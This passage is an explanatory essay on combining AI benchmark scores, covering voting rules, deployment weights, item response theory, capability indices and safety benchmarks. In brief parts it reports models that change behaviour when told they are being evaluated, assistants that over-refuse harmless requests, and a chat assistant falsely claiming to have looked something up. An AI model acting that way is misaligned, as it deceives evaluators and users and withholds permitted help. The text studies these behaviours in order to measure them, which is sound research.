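Averaging speeds instead of times can cause an even larger error. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 seconds to run another of the same size, while a second computer takes 20 seconds for each. The second computer finishes both programs in about 1/25 of the time, but the first computer's average speed is ten times higher. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of programs by the sum of 1/speed, avoids this error because it equals total work divided by total time. A company could make the same mistake by averaging an AI agent's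 tasks per hour over quick and slow jobs.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) uses an arithmetic mean for scores on seven benchmarks and a geometric mean for the energy each benchmark uses, so that the benchmarks that use the most energy don't dominate. This is reasonable for a general comparison, but someone who pays the electricity bill would want energy-intensive tasks to dominate if they are common in deployment, because the bill depends on total energy.

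The study also keeps score and energy separate instead of dividing one by the other, because a model that used very little energy could rank first on that ratio despite poor results. It identifies configurations that no other configuration matches or beats on both measures, and only 21 of 82 qualified. In one comparison, a Granite model scored 77.6 using 1,307 watt-hours, while a Gemma model scored 79.5 using 49 watt-hours. A buyer who cares only about score and energy can therefore rule out the Granite model without deciding how many points a watt-hour is worth.

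Another common method, min-max normalisation, gives the worst system on each task 0, the best 1, and the others a value in proportion. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, use it to compare how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. The result depends on who takes part, as an invented example shows:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Normalised mean without S | Normalised mean with S |
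|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| R | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| S | 20 | 55 | – | 0.17 |

S does worse than P and Q on both tasks, yet adding it moves Q ahead of P. S's score of 20 widens the scale on task 1, so P's 10-point lead there shrinks from half of the scale to a sixth. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100%, would prevent this.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

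A rule that uses only ranks treats each task as a voter who puts the systems in order. It needs no normalisation because ranks have no units. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to benchmarks, points out that plain averaging assumes that all the task metrics are of the same kind.

The simplest such rule averages each system's rank over the tasks. The Borda count gives a system one point for each rival it beats on each task, so with four systems first place is worth 3 points and last place 0. Mean win rate is the share of these comparisons that a system wins. When there are no ties, all three rules produce the same order. Pairwise majority can produce a different one, because it compares two systems at a time and ranks the one that wins on more tasks higher.

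All of these rules discard the size of each lead. A lead of 1 point counts as much as a lead of 40, even though the smaller one may be noise. The Borda count can also reverse the order of two leaders when weaker systems join. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, so A has 2 points and B has 1. Two weaker models, C and D, then enter:

| Task | Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
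| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although neither A nor B has changed and C and D are worse than B on every task. The new order may be right, since A came below two weak models on the third task and may be very bad at it. But the ranks don't show whether A scored 2 points below B or 50, and the size of A's penalty depends on how many models happened to enter. The original scores would show the gap directly.

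Adding a model can reverse the order of two others in real data too. In *Beyond Arrow* (February 2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues used data from HELM, a Stanford testing project, to rank 15 models on each of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. They ordered the models by average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

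Pairwise majority avoids the problem, because C and D have no effect on a direct comparison of A and B. But it can go round in a circle. In formal logic, the three metrics ranked three models as follows:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so there is no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

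### Arrow's theorem and a way round it

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this type has some such fault. With at least three systems and two tasks, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- It always gives a consistent order, with no circles.
- If every task puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
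- The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two systems.
- No single task determines the combined ranking regardless of the others.

Under the Borda count, adding a third system can reverse the order of two others, which breaks the fourth condition. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, which breaks the second. Ranking by one chosen task breaks the last, because that task alone decides the order. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that the theorem doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves. With a plain mean of unnormalised scores, adding a third system never reverses the order of two others. But using this mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every task, which may be false.

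Gordienko and colleagues try to solve this by dropping the first condition, since real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. One pattern that guarantees a consistent majority ranking is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be arranged in one line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric's ranking falls steadily in either direction from its top model. With an odd number of metrics, pairwise majority then meets the other four conditions.

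With three models, rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed in a line so that the middle one doesn't come last on any metric. In the formal logic example, each model came last on one metric, so no order makes the rankings single-peaked. On the human aging subject, the older of two GPT-4 versions never came last, so the rankings are single-peaked with that version in the middle. It beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

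The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41%. The share was 99.0% in settings with only accuracy metrics and 33.1% in settings that included speed or output length. The four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so they should rank the models almost identically, and the method is least needed there. Most of the model sets were also small, and a consistent line is easier to find for three models than for twenty.

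Majority voting often works even without single-peakedness. When models were ranked by one accuracy metric, speed and output length, the rankings for individual subjects were single-peaked 40% of the time, but pairwise majority voting gave a consistent order 81% of the time. A buyer may not need a full order. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other and, failing that, shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that ruled out at least one model.

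### Why varied tests give less stable rankings

Test builders usually want a varied set of tasks, so that a score reflects more than one skill. Zhang and Hardt found that more variety makes the combined ranking more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for rankings that look random. They measured sensitivity by making such irrelevant changes and recording the largest shift they could find in the final ranking.

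For seven benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was replacing some correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task but keeps their order. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, it was adding models from the bottom 80% of the leaderboard to a ranking of the top 20%.

Zhang and Hardt found that model rankings were more sensitive to changes on more diverse benchmarks. For score averages, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of model pairs that changed places and 0.77 with the largest move by any one model. For win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Two of the benchmarks were artificial, one made of identical tasks and one of random scores, and these extremes may account for part of the correlation. Real benchmarks still differed widely. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst change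 swapped 11% of pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change swapped 54%.

These are worst cases, found by a search that could replace up to 99% of the answers on some tasks. Ordinary benchmark errors would usually have a smaller effect. But even when the search had to leave at least half the answers on every task unchanged, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

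In an average, shrinking the gaps between models' scores on one task has the same effect on the ranking as giving that task less weight. The weights affect the ranking only when the tasks put the models in different orders, as they do with assistants A and B. In that case, the weights determine which model ranks first. A test builder could get a perfectly stable ranking by copying one task a hundred times, but that ranking wouldn't help predict performance on anything else. It is better to keep the varied tasks and justify the weights.

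### Taking the weights from the deployment

To forecast results in one deployment, a tester can weight the success rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of the deployment's requests, as in stratified sampling. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a deployment-weighted score this way, assuming that performance on each kind of request is the same in the test and in deployment. That assumption fails if, for example, one kind of request is harder in deployment than in the test.

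Weighting also adds noise when the benchmark contains few examples of a common kind of task. Suppose large changes make up 10% of a 1,000-task benchmark but 60% of tasks in deployment. The weighted score then depends mostly on 100 tasks. If the success rate is similar for large changes and other tasks, the weighted score is only about as precise as a score from 265 tasks with the right mix. Someone who knows the mix beforehand should choose the tasks to match it.

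Frequency isn't enough if some failures cost more than others. Let *w* be a task's share of use, *s* the system's success rate on it, *g* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of a failure. The expected value of one request is

Σ*w*[*sg* − (1 − *s*)*c*] = Σ*w*(*g* + *c*)*s* − Σ*wc*.

The last sum is the same for every system, so only the first affects the ranking. Each task's weight should therefore be proportional to *w*(*g* + *c*), its share of use times the difference in value between a success and a failure.

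Suppose 80% of a company's requests are small fixes, where success saves 20 minutes and failure wastes 10. The other 20% are large changes, where success saves 120 minutes and failure wastes 60. Assistant A succeeds on 90% of small fixes and 10% of large changes, while assistant B succeeds on 45% of each. If the tasks are weighted by frequency alone, A wins with 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 against B's 45. To account for time, each frequency can be multiplied by the difference in minutes between success and failure, which gives 0.8 × 30 = 24 for small fixes and 0.2 × 180 = 36 for large changes, or weights of 40% and 60%. A then scores 42 and B still scores 45, so B wins. B also saves more time on average, at 7.0 minutes per request against A's 5.2.

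Published indices rarely weight tasks by their share of the work in deployment. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 40% of the weight to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 30% to the easier levels of MATH, another mathematics test. Science questions get 20% and a test of truthfulness gets 10%. Few deployments would consist of 70% mathematics, but the paper calls these weights illustrative and checks whether its results hold with others.

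Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* comes closer, with indices for particular professions. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the profession's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. In the finance and accounting index, 30% of the weight goes to multi-step work such as building spreadsheets. The weights still describe the profession as a whole, and a particular firm may use AI for only a few of these activities. Mistakes in a frequent activity also aren't always serious.

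Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index isn't a forecast for any one deployment. Version 5.0.1 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In September 2026, the company reported that version 4.3 had somewhat different categories, weighted 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. Equal weights are easy to understand and hard to adjust in anyone's favour, but they suit a particular user only by coincidence.

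Wong and colleagues argue that no fixed weights are obviously correct, so their index scores each organisation using the weights that favour it most. Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several because nearly all the weight went to their one best measure. Assistants A and B would both get perfect scores this way, A for small fixes and B for large changes, so the index couldn't help anyone choose between them.

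### Fitting the weights to past outcomes

A company that has already used several assistants could estimate the weights from their past acceptance rates. It would run a regression to find the weights that make the combined benchmark score match those rates as closely as possible. The weights would then reflect what has predicted acceptance, including effects that nobody thought of.

Fitted weights can overfit, which means they match accidents in the data. METR's study of project maintainers covered five models. A formula with four benchmark weights and one constant could match all five acceptance rates exactly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to acceptance. More generally, a regression of outcomes on *k* unrelated benchmarks across *n* models will appear to explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average. With 12 models, that is 91% for 10 benchmarks and still 27% for 3.

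Weights are harder to estimate when benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same order, so a regression has little information about how to divide the weight between them. It might give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one. Those weights could fit past models well but predict badly for a new model that is strong in only one of the two.

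Testing the weights on models that weren't used to fit them can reveal the problem. Leaving out one model at a time helps, but if the data include three versions of the same assistant, any two will make the third easy to predict. Leaving out all of one developer's models, or fitting the weights on older releases and predicting newer ones, is a harder and fairer test.

When the company has few outcomes, it can also estimate fewer numbers. It could weight each task by its share of the company's own work and use past results only to correct the overall level, just as halving the automated grader's scores brought them close to the true acceptance rates in the first section. It would then need one or two estimates instead of ten. As more outcomes arrive, it can gradually adjust the weights to fit them.

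Fitted weights also depend on the outcome chosen. In wellbeing research, da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that weights from a regression on life satisfaction reflect statistical association, not how important each factor ought to be. Weights fitted to predict whether code is accepted may give security almost no weight if reviewers rarely notice security flaws. Other indices, such as those that estimate a hidden ability, take their weights from how benchmark scores vary together, but that pattern contains no information about any particular deployment.

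### Why the separate scores still matter

A combined score can hide the fact that different assistants are better at different tasks. In the example with time savings, A saves more on small fixes and B saves more on large changes. Sending each kind of request to the better assistant would save 17.8 minutes per request, compared with 7.0 for B alone and 5.2 for A alone. A company that saw only the combined scores for A and B would choose B for every request.

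Published indices hide similar differences. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives its category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tasks, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. An office that weighted knowledge work at 70% and general tasks at 30% would calculate a score of 37.9, while a laboratory that weighted coding and science at 50% each would get 16.0.

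Separate scores let each buyer use different weights, and let later researchers test which weights would have predicted an outcome. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) also publishes results for individual prompts, so a user could reclassify the tasks. Separate scores also make it easier to see when a high total comes from a few tasks. This matters because developers can manipulate some combining rules more easily than others, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) shows.

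Most readers will still look at the total first. Smith conceded in 1988 that people would use single numbers whatever the objections. A publisher can make the total less misleading by stating how far the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. For assistants A and B, it could report that A is better when small fixes carry more than 44% of the weight, and B when they carry less. A manager who knows only that most of the company's losses come from large changes could then choose correctly without working out exact weights.

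## What does a single capability index keep, and what does it lose?

A capability index uses results on many benchmarks to estimate a single ability assumed to underlie them. It keeps the broad difference between weak and strong models, so it is good for comparing one generation with another. It loses much of what distinguishes models of similar strength, and those are usually the models a buyer has to choose between. A single index of safety is harder to justify, because some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviour.

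### Item response theory

Most capability indices borrow from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each question, or item, has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and each test-taker has an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 4. A model with an ability of 1.5 answers it correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and a model with an ability of 0.5 does so 12% of the time. If the discrimination were 1, the chances would be 62% and 38%, so the item would be much less useful for distinguishing the two models.

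A program estimates all of these numbers together from the record of right and wrong answers. Items with high discrimination count for more in a model's estimated ability. The weights therefore depend on how the answers vary together, not on how much the tasks matter. A question about an obscure chess opening could get a large weight if strong models answered it correctly and weak ones didn't.

Once the difficulties are known, two models can answer different items and still get ability estimates on the same scale. Testers can also save effort by giving each model the items that reveal most about it. The information from an item is *a*²P(1 − P), so an item that a model has an even chance of passing gives about five times as much information as an equally discriminating one that it passes 95% of the time. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, chose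 items this way for eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, about ten chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight. A short test can only reproduce the full benchmark's score, so it won't predict behaviour in deployment if the full benchmark doesn't.

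Individual answers can also show that a total is misleading. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable record, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check for such records by telling models that they were being evaluated and should therefore behave as cautiously as possible. They set the cutoff so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. When the extra caution applied only to some requests, the check flagged at least 80% of runs for every wording of the instruction. When it applied to every request, the check flagged only 35% of runs overall, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like an ordinary model with a higher score.

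### From questions to whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*_b_*(C*_m_* − D*_b_*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the capability of model *m*, and D and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this equation.

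Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Many pairs of models had no benchmark in common, but other models can link them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | – | 50% |

Inverting the logistic curve turns a score *s* into ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Middle's capability is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3.6 units more difficult. Old's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and New's equals the hard one's. New is therefore 3.6 units more capable than Old, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

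This comparison depends entirely on Middle. If Middle had scored 30% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, the gap between Old and New would be 3.0 units. The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, so it needs many links. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). When a model's index rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A plain average would count the ARC-AGI gain more than twice as much, although both gains correspond to the same 5-point rise in the index.

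Ho and colleagues acknowledge that when an index uses whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 152 and its vision score implies 146. With equal weights, its index is about 149. Splitting the coding benchmark in two raises the index to about 150. Three similar coding benchmarks from different developers would also give coding three times the weight. Using results for individual questions would solve the splitting problem, but they aren't available for many benchmarks.

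The equation also leaves out specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the coding advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude, though its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

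Epoch AI therefore also publishes indices for particular fields. These keep the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes but re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Another option is to estimate several abilities at once, as *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does, but the result can be less stable. That index places groups of people on the same scales as AI models. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which shifted the dates when AI would overtake some of those groups by anywhere from a few months to years.

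### Time horizons

METR's time horizon also combines many results into one number, but its unit has a meaning outside the test. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. The logarithm of the human time takes the place of difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because task difficulty is based on human times, adding another AI model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' horizons.

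Solving the equation for 80% success gives a horizon of *h* × 2^(−1.39/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. Its 80% horizon is about two hours if β is 0.7 and about five hours if β is 2. The gap between the two horizons is large when the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed. For example, a model might fail a 20-minute task that depends on reading a diagram but complete a routine coding task that takes a person ten hours. More exceptions like these make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter.

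The 50% horizon alone therefore doesn't show which tasks someone could leave to an agent unattended. With β at 0.7, the same curve implies a 99% horizon of about five minutes, but that estimate would be very uncertain because it depends on a handful of failures on short tasks. METR's original tasks also involved software, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an accountant does in a day.

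The two aggregates are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 5-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. However, these comparisons include models from several generations, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate to some extent.

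### Does one number leave out anything useful?

Zhu investigated this using Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Zhu labels four of the benchmarks "economic": GDPval, a test of work in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench v2.1), and two tests of agents that use tools to help customers (τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

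Zhu used factor analysis to test whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If economic work required a separate ability, the four economic benchmarks should share a factor that the other benchmarks don't.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than random data would. Only one factor passed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and release date alone explained about half of the variance between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu adjusted the three-factor version for release date, the economic benchmarks did group together, but the group also included a general-knowledge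 test and a hard coding test, so "economic ability" would be a doubtful name for that factor.

The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a plain mean of the other scores explained 77% of the variance among models not used to fit the prediction, and three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, using three factors instead of the mean reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

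That gain appeared only with linear prediction methods. With two methods that combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu hadn't specified in the plan which method's result would count. The linear methods deserve more trust because they predicted the economic scores better and 96 examples are few for tree-based methods. But a gain that reverses with the choice of method is weak support for any particular set of factors.

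The two tests disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The strongest pattern in the scores accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units, and the second strongest for 0.91. Random data of the same size could produce a second pattern of up to 1.57, so the structural rule discarded the observed second pattern. A pattern that weak can still improve predictions slightly, and 96 configurations were enough to detect a small improvement. The factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. The mean therefore leaves out some useful information, but that information isn't specific to economic work.

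Both tests use data from one leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness. If the harness suited one developer's models better than another's, that could look like a difference in general ability. The predictive test was also fairly easy, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 also included the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard. An index would probably explain less than 77% of the variance on an entirely new kind of work.

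### Choosing between models released in the same month

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across several years of models but not at all among the similarly recent models a buyer is choosing between. Suppose progress over time gives scores on both benchmarks a standard deviation of 10 points, and each benchmark adds its own unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation across all the models is then 10²/(10² + 3²), or 0.92. Among models released in the same month, it is zero, because they share the same level of progress and differ only in the unrelated variation.

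Real benchmarks are less extreme. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If date explains half of the variance in each benchmark, as it does for the first factor, the correlation among models of the same date would be roughly (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.58, which is lower but far from zero. It would probably be lower still among the leading models alone, because the 0.58 also reflects small, cheap models that do worse on almost everything.

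Zhu made a similar adjustment by removing the linear trend with release date from every score. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This roughly 15-point change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) finds the same problem with model size. Ordinary factor analysis ignores size, so the main "ability" it extracts is largely a proxy for it. Kearns studied models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where, by Zhu's account, one factor explained 72% of the common variance and correlated with the number of parameters. Subtracting the score that a scaling law predicts for each model's size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

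Kearns models the effect of size as well as removing it. In his "structured capabilities" approach, size influences a model's abilities, which then influence its scores, with some measurement error. This approach predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitting data better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which leaves out measurement error and so overfits the benchmarks in that data. Zhu couldn't adjust for size in the same way because developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts.

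Adjusting for release date or model size removes real differences in capability, because newer and larger models are better at most tasks. The right comparison depends on what the buyer's options have in common. A company replacing a two-year-old assistant should count the whole improvement. One that has to run a model on its own server needs to know which benchmarks separate models of the same size. A company choosing between two products released this month needs to know how well a benchmark separates models released at the same time.

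The general index can help little with that last choice, as the newest models' scores show. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra had the highest score ever on the mathematics index, 170, but it scored 164 on the software-engineering index and didn't lead there. A software company that chose Astra for its general score would have been choosing it partly for its mathematical ability.

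A lead of 2 points may not be real either. In an earlier table from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (range 146.6 to 152.6) and Grok 4 scored 147.4 (range 144.6 to 150.0). Ranges of this size are too wide to rank most close competitors, though they can separate models 20 points apart.

### Why a single safety score is harder to justify

A capability index works as well as it does because models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Safety benchmarks don't have that pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to eight of them, using up to 192 language models and 5,067 items, and then compared the estimated abilities of 134 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in those abilities. Three explained 77%:

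- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, all of which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

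The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only ones of the eight whose grader searches for particular strings of text, so their agreement may come partly from the grading.

The models' abilities on some of the benchmarks were negatively correlated. The correlation between the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA was −0.56, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to give less truthful answers. Averaging two such scores cancels much of the difference between models on each benchmark. If both scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard deviation of only 4.7, compared with 8.8 if the correlation were +0.56. The average therefore makes models look more alike than they are, and noise makes up more of the remaining difference.

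The direction in which a benchmark is scored can affect how well a few items recover a ranking of models. In a separate analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen items. The recovered ranking correlated at 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three meant a stricter model, the correlation rose to 0.96. When they averaged all eight benchmarks and used 25 random items, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

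But a composite that is easier to recover isn't necessarily a better measure of safety. After the reversal, refusing harmless requests raises the score. Three invented assistants show the problem:

| Assistant | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Mean of both | Mean with a second refusal test | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 67.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Lax | 50% | 95% | 72.5 | 65.0 | 27.5 |
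| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

The strictness score averages the share of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that each assistant refuses. It measures one tendency consistently, but it ranks Strict well above Balanced, the assistant most people would prefer. The plain mean correctly puts Balanced first, but its order for Strict and Lax depends on how many refusal benchmarks it includes. Lax ranks above Strict with one refusal test and below it with two, even if both tests give identical results. The Epoch index has the same fault when a benchmark is split, but here the fault changes whether the mean rewards caution or helpfulness.

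Strictness also misses the skill a developer most wants to improve, which is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Across models, the correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks were −0.67 and −0.77. Squaring these shows that strictness on either benchmark explains only about half of the variation in how models treat harmless requests. Part of the rest probably comes from differences in this skill. A model that gets better at it can improve on both tests at once, but its strictness score might not change.

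The two refusal results are therefore more useful reported side by side than averaged. Neither is evidence about other misbehaviour, such as the chat assistant's false claims to have looked something up. A developer who needs one number for harm in deployment would do better to combine forecast rates of misbehaviour, weighted by seriousness, because those rates share a unit and a rise in any of them is bad.

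## How should results from different periods be pooled?

When a score changes from one month to the next, the model may have changed, people may be using it differently, or the tester may have changed the tasks, grader, harness or formula. Combining results from different periods without separating these causes can make a model look better or worse than it is.

The cleanest way to separate the effects of the model, its use and the grader is to vary one and hold the other two fixed. A deployment simulation shows the effect of the model when it gives two models the same old conversations and uses the same graders. Following one model for several weeks with an unchanged grader shows the effect of changing use, as long as the developer doesn't change the product. Scoring the same stored replies with an old grader and a new one shows the effect of the grader.

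### Changes in the mix of use

Suppose an assistant misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 responses in coding and 50 times in chat. When coding makes up 20% of its traffic and chat the rest, the overall rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 per 100,000. If coding grows to 60%, the overall rate falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26, although the model hasn't changed.

To remove this effect, the tester can calculate both totals with the same mix. The method matters most when the model changes too. In this example, a new version arrives while people are moving from chat to coding:

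| Version | Rate in coding | Rate in chat | Coding's share | Total | Total at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 50 | 20% | 42 | 42 |
| New | 12 | 55 | 60% | 29 | 46 |

The new version misbehaves more in both kinds of use, yet the total falls by 13. With the old mix of use, the total would have risen by 4. The shift towards coding therefore lowered the total by 17, more than offsetting the increase from the model's worse behaviour.

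The unadjusted total is still right for estimating how many users encountered the problem. The total at a fixed mix is better for judging the model. A forecast for next month should combine the latest rates with the expected mix.

Reweighting corrects only for shifts between groups the tester has defined. If people who once asked the assistant about recipes start asking it about their marriages, and both topics are in a single "chat" group, reweighting won't correct for the change. Finer groups help, but each contains fewer responses, so the reweighted total is noisier.

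### Variation within one deployment

Rates of misbehaviour can change a good deal while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. For categories with variation above the 75th percentile, the rate varied more between models.

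This doesn't prove that users caused the variation within deployments, because OpenAI changed the system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Chance must also have contributed. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A rate of 30 per 100,000 would then give about four cases a week, with a standard error of two, so a doubling from one week to the next would be unremarkable.

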